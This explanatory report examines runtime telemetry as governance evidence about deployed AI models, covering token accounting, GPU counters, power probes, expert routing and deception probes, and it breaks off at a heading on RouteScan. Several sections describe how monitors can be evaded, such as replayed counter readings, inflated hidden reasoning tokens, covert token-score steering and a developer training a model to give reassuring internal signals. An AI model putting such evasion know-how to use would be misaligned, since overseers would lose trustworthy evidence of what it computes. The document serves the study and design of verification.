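# Runtime telemetry as evidence about what deployed AI models compute

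## What runtime telemetry is and how a running model produces it

Runtime telemetry consists of measurements that software, hardware or outside instruments record while a trained AI model produces an output from an input, a process called inference. Examples include the token count on a customer's bill, a graphics processor's power draw and the numbers that pass between the model's layers. Providers, the organisations that run models and serve their outputs, collect much of this data to bill customers and keep their machines busy. The same measurements can serve as governance evidence, meaning records that someone other than the provider can use to decide whether a claim about an AI system is true.

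Interest in such evidence comes partly from a gap in regulation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer trains a model with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, but neither that threshold nor its US and UK counterparts attach any duty to inference. A developer can get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers, and a training threshold doesn't count this extra computation. Ansari distinguishes monitoring, which produces evidence of what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is trustworthy. Even a genuine record may not support the conclusion someone wants to draw from it.

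### The path of one request

A user's prompt to a chatbot goes first to a serving engine, the software that queues requests and runs the model on them. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes this process in vLLM, a mainstream engine. The engine gives the request an ID, records its arrival time and splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each represented by a number. The request then waits for the scheduler to select it. At this point a log can already hold some telemetry (the ID, arrival time and input length), although the model has not yet computed anything for this request.

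In the next step, called prefill, the engine sends all the prompt's tokens through the model's layers in one forward pass, or in several chunks if the prompt is long. For each token, every attention layer (the part that relates tokens to one another) stores a key vector and a value vector in a region of memory called the KV cache. At the end of prefill, the model produces a score for every token that could come next, and the engine uses these scores to pick the first token of the answer.

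The engine then starts decoding. It runs the newest token through the layers, reads the cache for all earlier tokens, and picks the next token. It repeats these steps until the model emits a stop token or the answer reaches its length limit.

Prefill usually makes heavy use of the processor's arithmetic units, while decode makes heavy use of the link to memory, because the chip must load all the model's weights (its learned numbers) for each small step. Hardware counters can therefore give some indication of which phase is running.

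A request's memory use indicates its length, because the cache it occupies at any instant is proportional to the number of tokens held there (*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, 2026). In an illustrative model with 32 layers, eight key-value heads of size 128 and two bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 32 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes, so a request of 8,000 tokens fills roughly a gigabyte. But vLLM reserves its cache memory at start-up and allocates it in blocks of 16 tokens. A device-level reading of occupied memory may therefore hardly change with traffic, while the engine's count of blocks in use follows it closely.

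When the answer is complete, the provider returns a usage record. Ansari lists the fields that the AI company Anthropic reports: input tokens, output tokens, tokens written to a cache, tokens read from a cache and "thinking" tokens spent on reasoning. The cache fields matter because engines reuse work. If 1,600 tokens of a 2,000-token prompt match an earlier prompt's opening, the engine can skip them and run prefill on only the other 400, so the input count, though correct, is a poor measure of the computation.

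### Signals from inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes between its input and its output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, many researchers read them from the residual stream, which *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes as the running sum to which every attention and MLP block adds its output. (An MLP block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) Each token has its own vector in the stream. A probe is a small classifier that uses these vectors to estimate whether some property, such as deception or harmful intent, is present.

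Engines do not normally keep a model's internal data. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these data, which need extra instrumentation to collect, with the metrics that mainstream serving systems export, such as processor use, memory use and error logs. The paper's tool captures the residual stream, the inputs and outputs of MLP blocks and the final scores. It cannot capture attention scores without changes to the fast, fused code that computes them, so "full access to internals" may leave gaps.

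Some models generate one more internal signal. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers hold a set of parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. That choice is expert routing. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ROUTESCAN*, write it as a rule: the router scores every expert and keeps the $K$ highest. Over a prompt of $T$ tokens, the loads $\ell_i$ on a layer's experts satisfy

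$$\sum_i \ell_i = TK,$$

provided that the system drops no tokens. A 100-token prompt with two experts per token always makes 200 assignments, whatever its subject. Any information about the content has to come from how those 200 fall across the experts. Ansari found that none of four large vendors exposes routing data to its customers, although every mixture-of-experts model generates them as it runs.

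At the top of the stack, the model's scores become token probabilities. Depending on its settings, the engine either picks the most likely token or samples one according to those probabilities. A log can record the probabilities of the chosen token and the alternatives, which give a much more detailed record than the text alone.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest signal to read and perhaps the easiest to overinterpret. The decode loop produces it token by token, the same way it produces the answer, so it is an output of the computation rather than a log of it. Ansari accordingly treats reasoning traces as available today but limited by their faithfulness, meaning how well the written steps match the process that led to the answer.

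### Why shared batches blur the record

Loading all the weights to serve one user at a time would waste most of a processor's capacity, so engines run many requests through the model together. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves at the end of a step and a waiting request can join at the next, so neither has to wait for the rest of the batch to finish.

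Inside the model, the batch is a single table with one row per token. Suppose that in one step Anna's request is decoding and fills row 0, the first five tokens of Ben's new prompt fill rows 1 to 5, and Chloe's request, also decoding, fills row 6. Anna's answer then ends, so in the next step Ben's last three prompt tokens fill rows 0 to 2 and Chloe's newest token fills row 3, which previously held Ben's data. Khatri's software therefore has to use the scheduler's data at every step to work out which request each row belongs to. A monitor that gets this wrong will attribute one user's activations to another user.

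Hardware readings, such as a power meter's, cover all the requests on a chip together. Dividing a power reading by token counts to estimate each request's share assumes that every token uses the same energy, which is often false. With a prompt of $S$ tokens and an answer of $T$ tokens, the decode steps read about $S+1$, $S+2$, ..., $S+T$ cache entries, or roughly $TS + T^2/2$ in total. If two requests each produce 100 tokens, but one has a prompt of 100 tokens and the other a prompt of 10,000, the second causes about 67 times as much cache traffic. No vendor in Ansari's survey reports energy per request.

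What a single reading covers therefore depends on where somebody takes it:

| Signal | Where it arises | What one reading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | Serving engine | One request |
| Processor use, power | Device counters and meters | Everything on the device in that interval |
| Cache memory | Engine's block table, or the device | One request in the table; all requests on the device |
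| Activations | Between and within layers | One token, after mapping rows to requests |
| Expert routing | Router in each expert layer | One token in software; the whole batch in hardware counters |
| Token probabilities | Final layer | One token |
| Reasoning text | Decode loop | One request |

### Who holds the record, and how others can check it

A developer trains the model. The provider runs it, sometimes on machines owned by a separate cloud host, and users send it prompts. The verifier, such as a regulator, auditor or customer, checks the provider's claim. A third-party attester is an outside body that measures or examines something and signs a statement about it. One company may be developer, provider and host at once, in which case the party with the most to gain from a claim also controls nearly all the telemetry. Lv and colleagues assume that the provider follows the audit protocol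 but will not disclose prompts or outputs. In practice, a verifier cannot always count on the provider to follow the protocol.

Three tools help verify the record itself. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. If someone alters one digit in a million-line log, the log's fingerprint no longer matches the original. But anybody can compute a hash, so an operator who rewrites a log can also publish a new fingerprint for it. The check works only if the verifier got the original fingerprint from a source that the operator could not alter.

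A digital signature ties the data to a signer. The signer produces it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, says a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also use the signature to show a third party who signed, which makes it hard for a provider to disown its log later. A valid signature doesn't show that the data is true, because a provider can sign a false token count.

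The cryptography used to sign telemetry can also weaken over time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include the signature schemes FIPS 204 and FIPS 205. Whether signed telemetry can be relied on for years therefore depends partly on which scheme was used to sign it.

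Attestation is a signed statement about what ran or what was measured, which a verifier can check. *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues from the internet's main engineering body, divides the work among roles and compares the process to using a passport. The citizen (attester) submits documents, the issuing agency (verifier) checks them, and the immigration desk (relying party) acts on the result. A regulator may be both verifier and relying party, or leave the checking to someone else. The architecture also distinguishes the environment being measured from the one that measures it, because software that reports on itself can give false results. One way to separate the two is to use a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and signs a fingerprint of the loaded software.

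### From a record to a claim

Using telemetry as evidence requires four things: a claim, a signal that bears on it, a reason to trust the record of that signal, and an inference from the record to the claim. Suppose a provider bills a customer for 1,200 output tokens. The claim is that the model generated that many, and the signal is the engine's count. The customer has a good reason to trust the record because they can count the tokens in the text themselves. The inference is trivial because the count and the claim concern the same thing. But if 900 of the tokens were hidden reasoning, the customer could count only the other 300 and would need a different reason to trust the count of the hidden tokens.

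*AIREP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording individual decisions in AI systems, keeps separate families of evidence for the decision, the control applied, the execution and the effect, so that people don't mistake one for another. For example, a record of a decision to block an action does not count as proof that the block worked. The protocol also keeps missing or conflicting evidence visible and does not count it as a pass.

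Even an accurate, authenticated log can lead to a wrong conclusion about what a chip computed. Suppose a provider promises to devote a processor's full capacity to a safety evaluation for one hour, then hands over a log showing 100% utilisation throughout. The signature is valid and the log matches what the chip reported. But NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines utilisation as the percentage of a short sample period in which at least one kernel, a program on the graphics processor, was executing. One small kernel running continuously would produce a 100% reading while most of the chip sat idle. Another customer's traffic would also produce that reading. The provider would need to report a different measurement to show that it kept its promise, because a stronger signature would not change what utilisation measures.

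The inference often relies on a detector that scores each request, so it has an error rate. A false positive is a harmless request that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Suppose a detector gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the provider flags everything above 0.55, it catches three harmful requests, misses one (a false negative rate of 25%) and flags one harmless request (a false positive rate of 20%). Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four harmful requests but also flags three harmless ones.

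AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, without fixing a threshold. Google explains it as the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example, the harmful request has the higher score in 16 of the 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8.

Lv and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.91 for a detector that uses hardware traces of expert routing, tested on kinds of harmful request that were not in its training data. The traces carry a real signal, but the AUROC does not measure how many harmless requests the detector would flag. To estimate that, a verifier also needs the detector's threshold and the share of harmful requests in actual traffic. If 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, a detector with a 20% false negative rate and a 1% false positive rate will catch eight of them and flag about 100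 harmless ones, so about 7% of its flags will be correct.

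## Choosing the claim to be proved and the signals that bear on it

A provider's statement about its system often contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence. Suppose a provider tells a regulator that in November its European customers used the model the regulator had evaluated, with the safety filter on. It adds that the service stayed under an agreed limit on computation, that customers used it for ordinary office work, and that a probe for deception never raised an alarm. This statement contains five kinds of claim: which model ran, under which settings, how much it computed, what kind of work it did, and what internal state it was in during that work.

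No single signal covers all five. A hash of the weights can help identify the model but gives no information about the filter. Token counts bear on the amount of computation, though a small model and a large one can produce the same count. The people in a position to fake the evidence also differ from claim to claim:

| Claim | Candidate signals | Who could falsify them |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran | Model name in the response; hash of the weights; hardware attestation | The provider, by hashing one model and serving another; for attestation, anyone who controls the signing keys |
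| Under which settings | Hashes of the system prompt (the provider's hidden instructions), filters and sampling settings; change logs | The provider; a company that builds a product on the model and adds its own prompts or filters |
| How much it computed | Token and cache counts; power readings; device counters | The provider for counts; whoever runs the machines for power and counters |
| What kind of work it did | Expert-routing logs; device counters; request records | The provider; a user who disguises one task as another |
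| What internal state accompanied it | Activations; probe scores; reasoning text | The provider, by recording a different run; a developer who trains the model to give reassuring signals |

If an independent host owns the data centre and reads the power meter, the provider can't alter that reading alone.

A claim also needs a scope, which in the example is "in November" and "European customers", and the scope is part of what the provider has to prove. Genuine logs from one data centre can miss half the traffic, so the verifier should ask about coverage, the share of the provider's inference that the telemetry records.

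The kind of work is probably the hardest of the five to establish without reading users' requests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory bandwidth. But nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on workloads built to evade them. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from workloads such as climate simulations, and Ansari found no published false positive rate for detecting training that way. Recognising training is also easier than working out what users asked a finished model to do, though expert-routing logs may help with the harder task.

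### Why a claim about the model must name the runtime settings

Auditors often study a service from outside by sending it prompts and analysing the answers. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) explains why this method generally can't trace a behaviour to the model itself. A provider can surround the weights with a system prompt, retrieved documents, edits to the activations, adjustments to the token scores, and filters. If a chatbot keeps recommending one brand, the cause could be any of these or the model's training.

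Camargo proves the point for adjustments to token scores. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $w$ in some context. The provider adds $\lambda s(w)$ to that token's score, where $s$ is a rule that favours some tokens over others and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The probability that users actually face becomes

$$P_{\text{served}}(w) \propto P(w)\,e^{\lambda s(w)}.$$

Now suppose the provider wants the served probabilities to match some target $Q$. It can set

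$$s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

and then $P$ cancels, leaving exactly $Q$. The only condition is that $Q$ gives no weight to tokens that the model would never produce. But a different provider could train a model whose own probabilities are $Q$ and serve it with no adjustment at all. The two services would behave identically.

Suppose a model recommends brand A 40% of the time and brand B 60% of the time. A hidden rule that doubles A's probability and divides B's by three gives 80% and 20%. Retraining the model could give the same split. An auditor who collects a million answers will measure the 80% very precisely but still not know whether a hidden rule or retraining produced it.

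To imitate another model exactly in every context, a provider would in practice have to run that model to get its probabilities. Tilting answers towards a brand or a political framing is much easier. Camargo presents this threat as technically feasible but offers no evidence that any major provider does it covertly. The closest precedent is watermarking, in which a service slightly shifts its token probabilities so that software can later recognise the text.

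More access can help an auditor narrow down the cause. Camargo's list of what helps includes token probabilities, open weights, timing measurements and internal instrumentation. A reference copy of the model is especially useful because the auditor can run the same prompts on it and on the deployed system. But a difference between the two doesn't by itself show what caused it. The provider may have added a steering rule, used another version of the weights, or changed the system prompt or a sampling setting.

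An outside test can support a claim such as "this service favoured brand A in 80% of answers during the first week of November". The dates matter because a provider can change its settings overnight and keep the same model name. To claim that the model itself is biased towards brand A, an auditor also needs to know what else in the service could have affected the answers.

Camargo suggests making claims about the model checkable with a deployment manifest, which lists hashes of the weights, system prompt, retrieval setup, activation edits, token-score rules and sampling settings. The provider could keep the contents private while an authorised auditor checks whether anything changed between evaluation and production. The claim in the opening example would then include the hash of the evaluated weights, the versions of the system prompt and filter, and any retrieval or steering in use throughout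 November.

A system prompt that includes the current date would have a new hash every day, so the provider would have to hash the template and record separately what it fills in. The manifest is also only the provider's declaration until something, such as hardware attestation, ties it to the software that ran. A matching hash shows that a steering rule stayed the same, but not whether the rule was fair.

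### What providers already report for each request

The usage record returned with each answer is mainly evidence of how much the model computed, and even for that purpose the same field name can have different meanings.

A regulator who added up `input_tokens` across providers would get a total with no clear meaning, because providers count cached tokens differently. Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje* ("Create a message"), a reference page for developers, includes a sample response with 2,095 input tokens, 2,051 tokens written to the cache and 2,051 read from it. The total input is the sum of the three, or 6,197, according to notes on Anthropic's fields that the toolmaker Glitch9 reproduces. OpenAI includes cached and cache-write tokens in its input count, so `input_tokens` would be 2,095 under Anthropic's convention and 6,197 under OpenAI's.

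The output count can also differ from the number of tokens in the visible text. AWS's *TokenUsage* defines it as the number of tokens the model generated for the request. Glitch9's notes give the example of an empty answer from Claude, Anthropic's model, which still has a non-zero output count. Anthropic warns that a request using its server-side tools can call the model more than once, so the output can exceed the customer's limit. A customer's recount may therefore differ slightly from the reported count, so a small mismatch is weak evidence of overcharging.

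Token counts also don't give the amount of arithmetic. Generating a thousand tokens takes $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations with a model that performs 20 billion operations per token, and $2 \times 10^{14}$ with one that performs 200 billion. To check the limit on computation in the opening example, the regulator would need to know which model produced the tokens, and would need the cache counts to allow for work that the engine reused.

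Reasoning tokens are even harder to check, because the customer sees only their count and at most a summary of the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the company bills them as output but doesn't show them through its programming interface. A call may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) reproduces an example call that used 2,624.

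Some interfaces have left out even the count of reasoning tokens. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash model posted a record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 answer tokens and a total of 175, which leaves 142 tokens unlabelled. These were presumably used for reasoning, since another Google interface listed reasoning tokens separately for the same model.

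A provider could inflate a hidden token count by reporting more tokens than the model generated, or by making the model generate extra tokens that do nothing for the answer. The count is accurate in the second case, so *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) argues that an audit should check whether the reported tokens correspond to meaningful computation as well as whether the number is plausible.

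*CoIn* (2025) proposes a way to do both. A third-party auditor checks the count against a hash tree built from fingerprints of the hidden tokens, then tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the task. In experiments, this method detected inflation with a success rate of up to 94.7%. But *Token Inflation* (2026) showed that a provider could evade the audit with reused or invented reasoning, because the provider still controlled the evidence.

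Some providers also report where they served a request. Anthropic does this in a field that its software documentation, *Class*, defines as the region where inference took place. Anthropic's *Data residency* allows only two settings, "us" and "global", and under "global" inference may run in any available geography. Neither value could show that European customers' requests stayed in Europe. The "us" setting costs 1.1 times the standard price, but customers can't confirm from the field alone that inference ran in the US. Ansari treats such records as evidence of where a provider admitted and routed a request, because they don't measure the chip's location.

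Data can also be stored or processed outside the region where inference runs. Anthropic notes that US-only inference for its enterprise product doesn't control where the organisation's data is stored or where connected services such as Slack process it.

The rest of the record provides only limited evidence about the model and its settings. Anthropic's sample response includes the model's name, a service tier and a speed mode, but no hash of the weights and no description of any steering or filtering. These fields identify the product that the customer bought, but Camargo's manifest would support a stronger claim.

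### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, from September 2026, surveys a wider set of tools. It sorts twenty mechanisms into six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement, such as output filters and rate limits. To enter the list, a mechanism needed at least one academic source and one vendor source (a documented lack of the feature could count), and it had to be distinct from the others. Ansari then rated each on a four-point scale:

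| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider has the underlying commercial technology in production | Fifteen, including token accounting, region records, account tracing, signed tool calls and reasoning traces |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs integration or scaling, over roughly two to three years | Expert-routing logs; attested inference in a TEE |
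| Requires R&D | Key components are missing, with roughly five to ten years of work left | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference; a hardware-backed certificate for each output |
| Speculative | The idea exists only as an academic concept | Energy and cost monitoring per request |

The ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI and AWS Bedrock, in copies dated 22 May 2026. Ansari searched these documents by keyword and did not read them in full, which matters most for AWS, whose user guide is about 4,800 pages long. The survey therefore shows what vendors said they offered in May. It doesn't test whether the features work as described, and it doesn't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines.

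A second rater, an engineer with no earlier part in the project, independently rated seven randomly chosen mechanisms. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the others. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. Here the raw agreement was 5/7, or 0.714, and chance would have produced about 0.388, given how often each rater used each rating. The plain kappa is therefore

$$\frac{0.714 - 0.388}{1 - 0.388} \approx 0.53.$$

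Ansari's headline figure of 0.74 comes from a version of the agreement statistic, chosen in advance, that squares the distance between ratings and so treats one-step disagreements as minor. With only seven mechanisms, changing one rating would move the figure by about 0.13. The second rater worked from Ansari's descriptions of the mechanisms and vendors, so the check gives some support to the judgements but little to the facts behind them.

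### Why "deployable" does not mean fit as evidence

Ansari's top rating means that the commercial technology exists. A separate analysis of who might try to defeat each mechanism distinguishes four roles: the developer, the deployer (who serves the model or builds it into a product), the user, and the fine-tuner (who modifies the weights). Each role is divided into low, medium and high capability, giving twelve kinds of adversary.

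Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms rate adequate against a low-capability user. Against a high-capability deployer, such as a state, seventeen rate inadequate and the other three (TEE attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) rate partial. These ratings are lower largely because a state can run models on its own machines, outside the commercial platforms whose meters and filters most of the mechanisms depend on. It might also compromise the keys behind signatures and attestations.

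A regulator checking an ordinary company may care more about the medium-capability deployer. Ansari rates only two mechanisms as adequate against that deployer, TEE attestation and signed tool calls, and the rating for TEE attestation assumes that providers already offer it with their inference services. Ansari also rates the six monitoring mechanisms against deployers at all three capability levels. Only one of those 18 ratings is "adequate", for account identity and request tracing against a low-capability deployer.

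The individual ratings deserve less weight than the overall pattern, because nobody re-rated this part of the work and some entries look inconsistent. For instance, token accounting is rated inadequate against a low-capability deployer but partial against a medium-capability one, although a more capable adversary should be harder to stop.

A plausible explanation for the overall pattern is that providers built many of these tools to bill customers and stop abuse, so the tools protect the provider from the user rather than giving a verifier the protection it needs from the provider. Token accounting is deployable in Ansari's sense because the four vendors already do it, but the vendor that bills for the tokens also counts them. Evaluation reports are also deployable, but none of the vendors that offer them signs the results cryptographically.

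A signature may not help the party that needs the evidence. Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its own systems can confirm, when a customer sends a block back, that Claude generated it. Ansari counts this as deployable under signed tool calls, while the second rater chose "near-term" because no full chain of provenance was in wide use. The second rater's threshold is more useful for a regulator, because the existing signature lets Anthropic detect a customer's forgery but gives an outsider no independent way to check what Anthropic ran.

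## Reading hardware counters and expert routing

An outsider who can't rely on a provider's usage records can look at the hardware instead. The current a graphics processor (GPU) draws, its temperature and its memory use all depend on the work it is doing, so measuring them can show something about that work without exposing anybody's prompts. Much of the research is about whether a machine that is supposed to be serving a finished model is really training a new one.

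### Counters that the chip reports about itself

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, provides basic counters for the company's GPUs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of them: processor activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the machine or give access to the model's weights or its users' text.

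The two researchers collected about 117 GPU-hours of readings from some 1,400 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. The runs covered training, inference and other heavy work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, labelled each 30-second window as training or not. Its accuracy was 98.2% overall and averaged 97.6% on ordinary workloads of a kind left out of its training data. Both figures depend on the operator reporting the counters in good faith.

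The classifier also raised a false alarm on 3.1% of the windows without training. A GPU that serves a finished model all day goes through 2,880 such windows, so at that rate it would trigger about 88 false alarms. A verifier would have to look for long stretches of flagged windows instead of reacting to each one.

Training stands out partly because it takes more arithmetic per token. After the forward pass runs a token through the model, the backward pass calculates how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation. Training on a token therefore uses roughly three times the energy of running the model on it. The counters don't include the number of tokens, so the classifier also has to use patterns over time, such as how regularly the power rises and falls.

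These patterns carry over to new hardware if the classifier is trained on enough different chips. It was at least 99.4% accurate on the ninth GPU model after training on the other eight, though the chips ran many of the same workloads. When it was trained on a single consumer card, its accuracy on data-centre chips was often below 50%.

None of this helps if the operator makes up the numbers. The software that returns the counters runs on the operator's machine, and Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this software could report values nobody measured or replay old readings from permitted work. Ansari notes that chip makers designed the existing counters for debugging, not to resist tampering.

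Rahman and Tajdari list three things that a verifier would need before relying on counter readings. The first is a path from the counter to the monitor that the operator's software can't alter. The second is a hardware key that signs each reading together with a fresh random number, so that an old reading can't pass as a new one. The third is secure boot for the monitoring program, a start-up check that would stop the operator from swapping in a more lenient version.

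The counters are more useful today when someone other than the suspected party reads them. A cloud host that rents GPUs to an AI developer can read the counters itself, and the developer has no control over the host's software. Even then, disguising training makes it harder to recognise, and detection fell to between 43% and 87% for the most difficult kinds of disguise that the classifier hadn't seen before.

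### Timing a puzzle instead of reading a counter

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, assume that the verifier can trust neither the computer nor the GPU inside it. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the reply. If the chip is busy with something else, the puzzle has to compete with that work and the reply comes late. They tried four puzzles, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the chip:

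| Test | Task | What delays the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until one has a hash below a target | Other use of the memory and general-purpose cores |
| Delay function | Carry out a chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result | Other use of the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | Other use of the tensor cores, which do most of a language model's arithmetic |
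| Memory residency | Hash a 60-gigabyte block of random data kept in the GPU's memory | Anything that pushes the block out of that memory |

Proof of work is the noisiest of these because solving it depends on luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the mean. If a puzzle takes 10 seconds on average, an idle chip still needs more than 20 seconds about 14% of the time. Averaging $n$ replies shrinks the spread by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a verifier needs about 100 replies to estimate the average to within 10%. The delay function has a fixed number of steps, so its times are much steadier.

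In tests on NVIDIA's T4, a small language model that occupied 2 gigabytes slowed the proof-of-work replies moderately, and one that occupied 9 gigabytes slowed them more. The matrix puzzle showed a similar pattern on the larger H100.

The verifier can check the answer without repeating the matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices $A$ and $B$ of size $N$ takes about $2N^3$ operations, or $7 \times 10^{13}$ here. To check a claimed product $C$, the verifier can pick a random vector $r$ and test whether $A(Br) = Cr$, which takes only about $6N^2$ operations. Monfared and colleagues use five rounds of this test, which together take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication. With random vectors of zeros and ones, a wrong product passes all five rounds with probability at most 1/32.

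The memory test gave the clearest result. On an H100, replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the random block was in ordinary system memory than in the GPU's own memory. A 72-billion-parameter model was too big to share the GPU with the block and forced part of the block out, which caused a visible delay. The test used little extra power and barely slowed other work, because the challenges came only occasionally, at random intervals of up to two minutes. The other three puzzles ran continuously and used noticeably more power.

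But 60 gigabytes is three quarters of the memory on a standard H100, so this test is probably better for confirming that a chip is idle than for monitoring one that serves customers. Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and didn't estimate error rates for any of the four puzzles. A late reply shows only that something competed for the chip, and it may have been a model the provider was allowed to run.

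### Measuring from outside the machine

A verifier can bypass the operator's software by bringing its own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field around a cable, to the power supply of a single H200 GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work at ten million samples a second, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

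The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the GPU rewrites the weights at the end of a training step. Memory speed appears to limit this part of the work, so the chip briefly draws less current. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and keeping only one sample in 256 hardly reduced the accuracy, so a slower and cheaper instrument might be enough. The main practical obstacle is that somebody has to attach the probe to the chip's power supply and make sure nobody interferes with it.

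Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe to check whether a GPU was doing the work its operator declared. The verifier first records the declared work, which in this study was prefill, decode and idling. A model learns the patterns in those recordings and raises an alarm when the current departs from them, so it needs no examples of training workloads. In a day of test recordings, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

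The false alarm rate is less certain than it looks because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and spent less than half an hour on declared decoding. The monitor raised no alarms during that decoding, but with so little data, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 6.3 an hour.

An alarm from this monitor shows that the GPU is running undeclared work, but not whether that work is training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference recordings, every window of prefill triggered it too. A provider would therefore have to declare every kind of work its machines do, and the verifier would have to record it. That was manageable with one GPU running a model of 168 million parameters, but a commercial service runs far larger models under constantly changing loads.

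A mistake in the reference can also disable the monitor without anyone noticing. In one test, Kimpson fitted the model only to recordings of decoding, but set the alarm threshold using recordings of both decoding and idling. The unfamiliar idle recordings scored high and raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes of training, and its lack of alarms during declared work looked normal.

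A verifier can test for this fault by running some known training on the GPU. The working monitor flagged all of it and the broken one flagged 0.17%. A monitor that passes this test could still miss training mixed with declared work, which can be harder to spot than ordinary training. The verifier also needs to supervise the reference recordings, because training that runs during them can make the monitor miss training in the same way.

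A regulator may find it easier to meter a whole building's power than to measure every chip's. When many GPUs train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this cycle as its frequency changes. The detector identified at least 96% of undisguised training at a 1% false alarm rate, using five minutes of building power readings taken twice a second. But the power data came from a simulation, and the detector would also respond to other equipment with a similar cycle.

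Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much a machine computed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured a range of 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation on NVIDIA's A100, mostly because some number formats need far more energy than others. One hundred joules could therefore power anywhere from about 5 trillion to about 127 trillion operations.

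From such measurements they calculated $\beta$, the largest amount of undeclared computation that a power reading can't rule out. It is expressed as a multiple of the machine's full capacity over the same period, in the number format that the operator declared. With power readings alone, the worst case was $\beta = 1.16$, when declared work took up 42% of capacity. The other 58% could in principle hold undeclared work in a format that runs twice as fast, and $0.58 \times 2 = 1.16$. $\beta$ fell to 0.059 when the verifier could impose the strictest set of additional checks, including rerunning the declared work.

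### A public collection of ordinary readings

Most of these methods need recordings of known work, and the existing collections are small. Rahman and Tajdari used machines with at most eight GPUs, and both current-probe studies used one. Under a proposal for an Open Compute Verification Observatory, publicly funded computing centres would publish the counter readings from their AI runs, labelled with the work that produced them. The observatory could start with Alps, a Swiss cluster with more than 10,000 GPUs that is used to develop Apertus, a model with public weights and training data. It could later add outside probes, network monitoring and attestation.

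The idea draws on Galmon, a network of volunteers who monitor navigation satellites. After Europe's Galileo system went down for about a week in July 2019 and official channels gave little information, volunteers built their own monitoring system in about two months. Satellites broadcast to everyone, but GPU readings stay inside a data centre unless the operator publishes them.

One objection is that the centres that volunteer are not the ones people worry about. A company could also join, cite its participation as proof of good behaviour, and argue that compulsory checks are unnecessary. The observatory would be more useful as a source of reference data than as a check on its members. With readings from thousands of ordinary jobs, researchers could estimate how often a detector raises false alarms, which they can't do from half an hour of decoding on one GPU.

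### How RouteScan turns thread counts into a risk score

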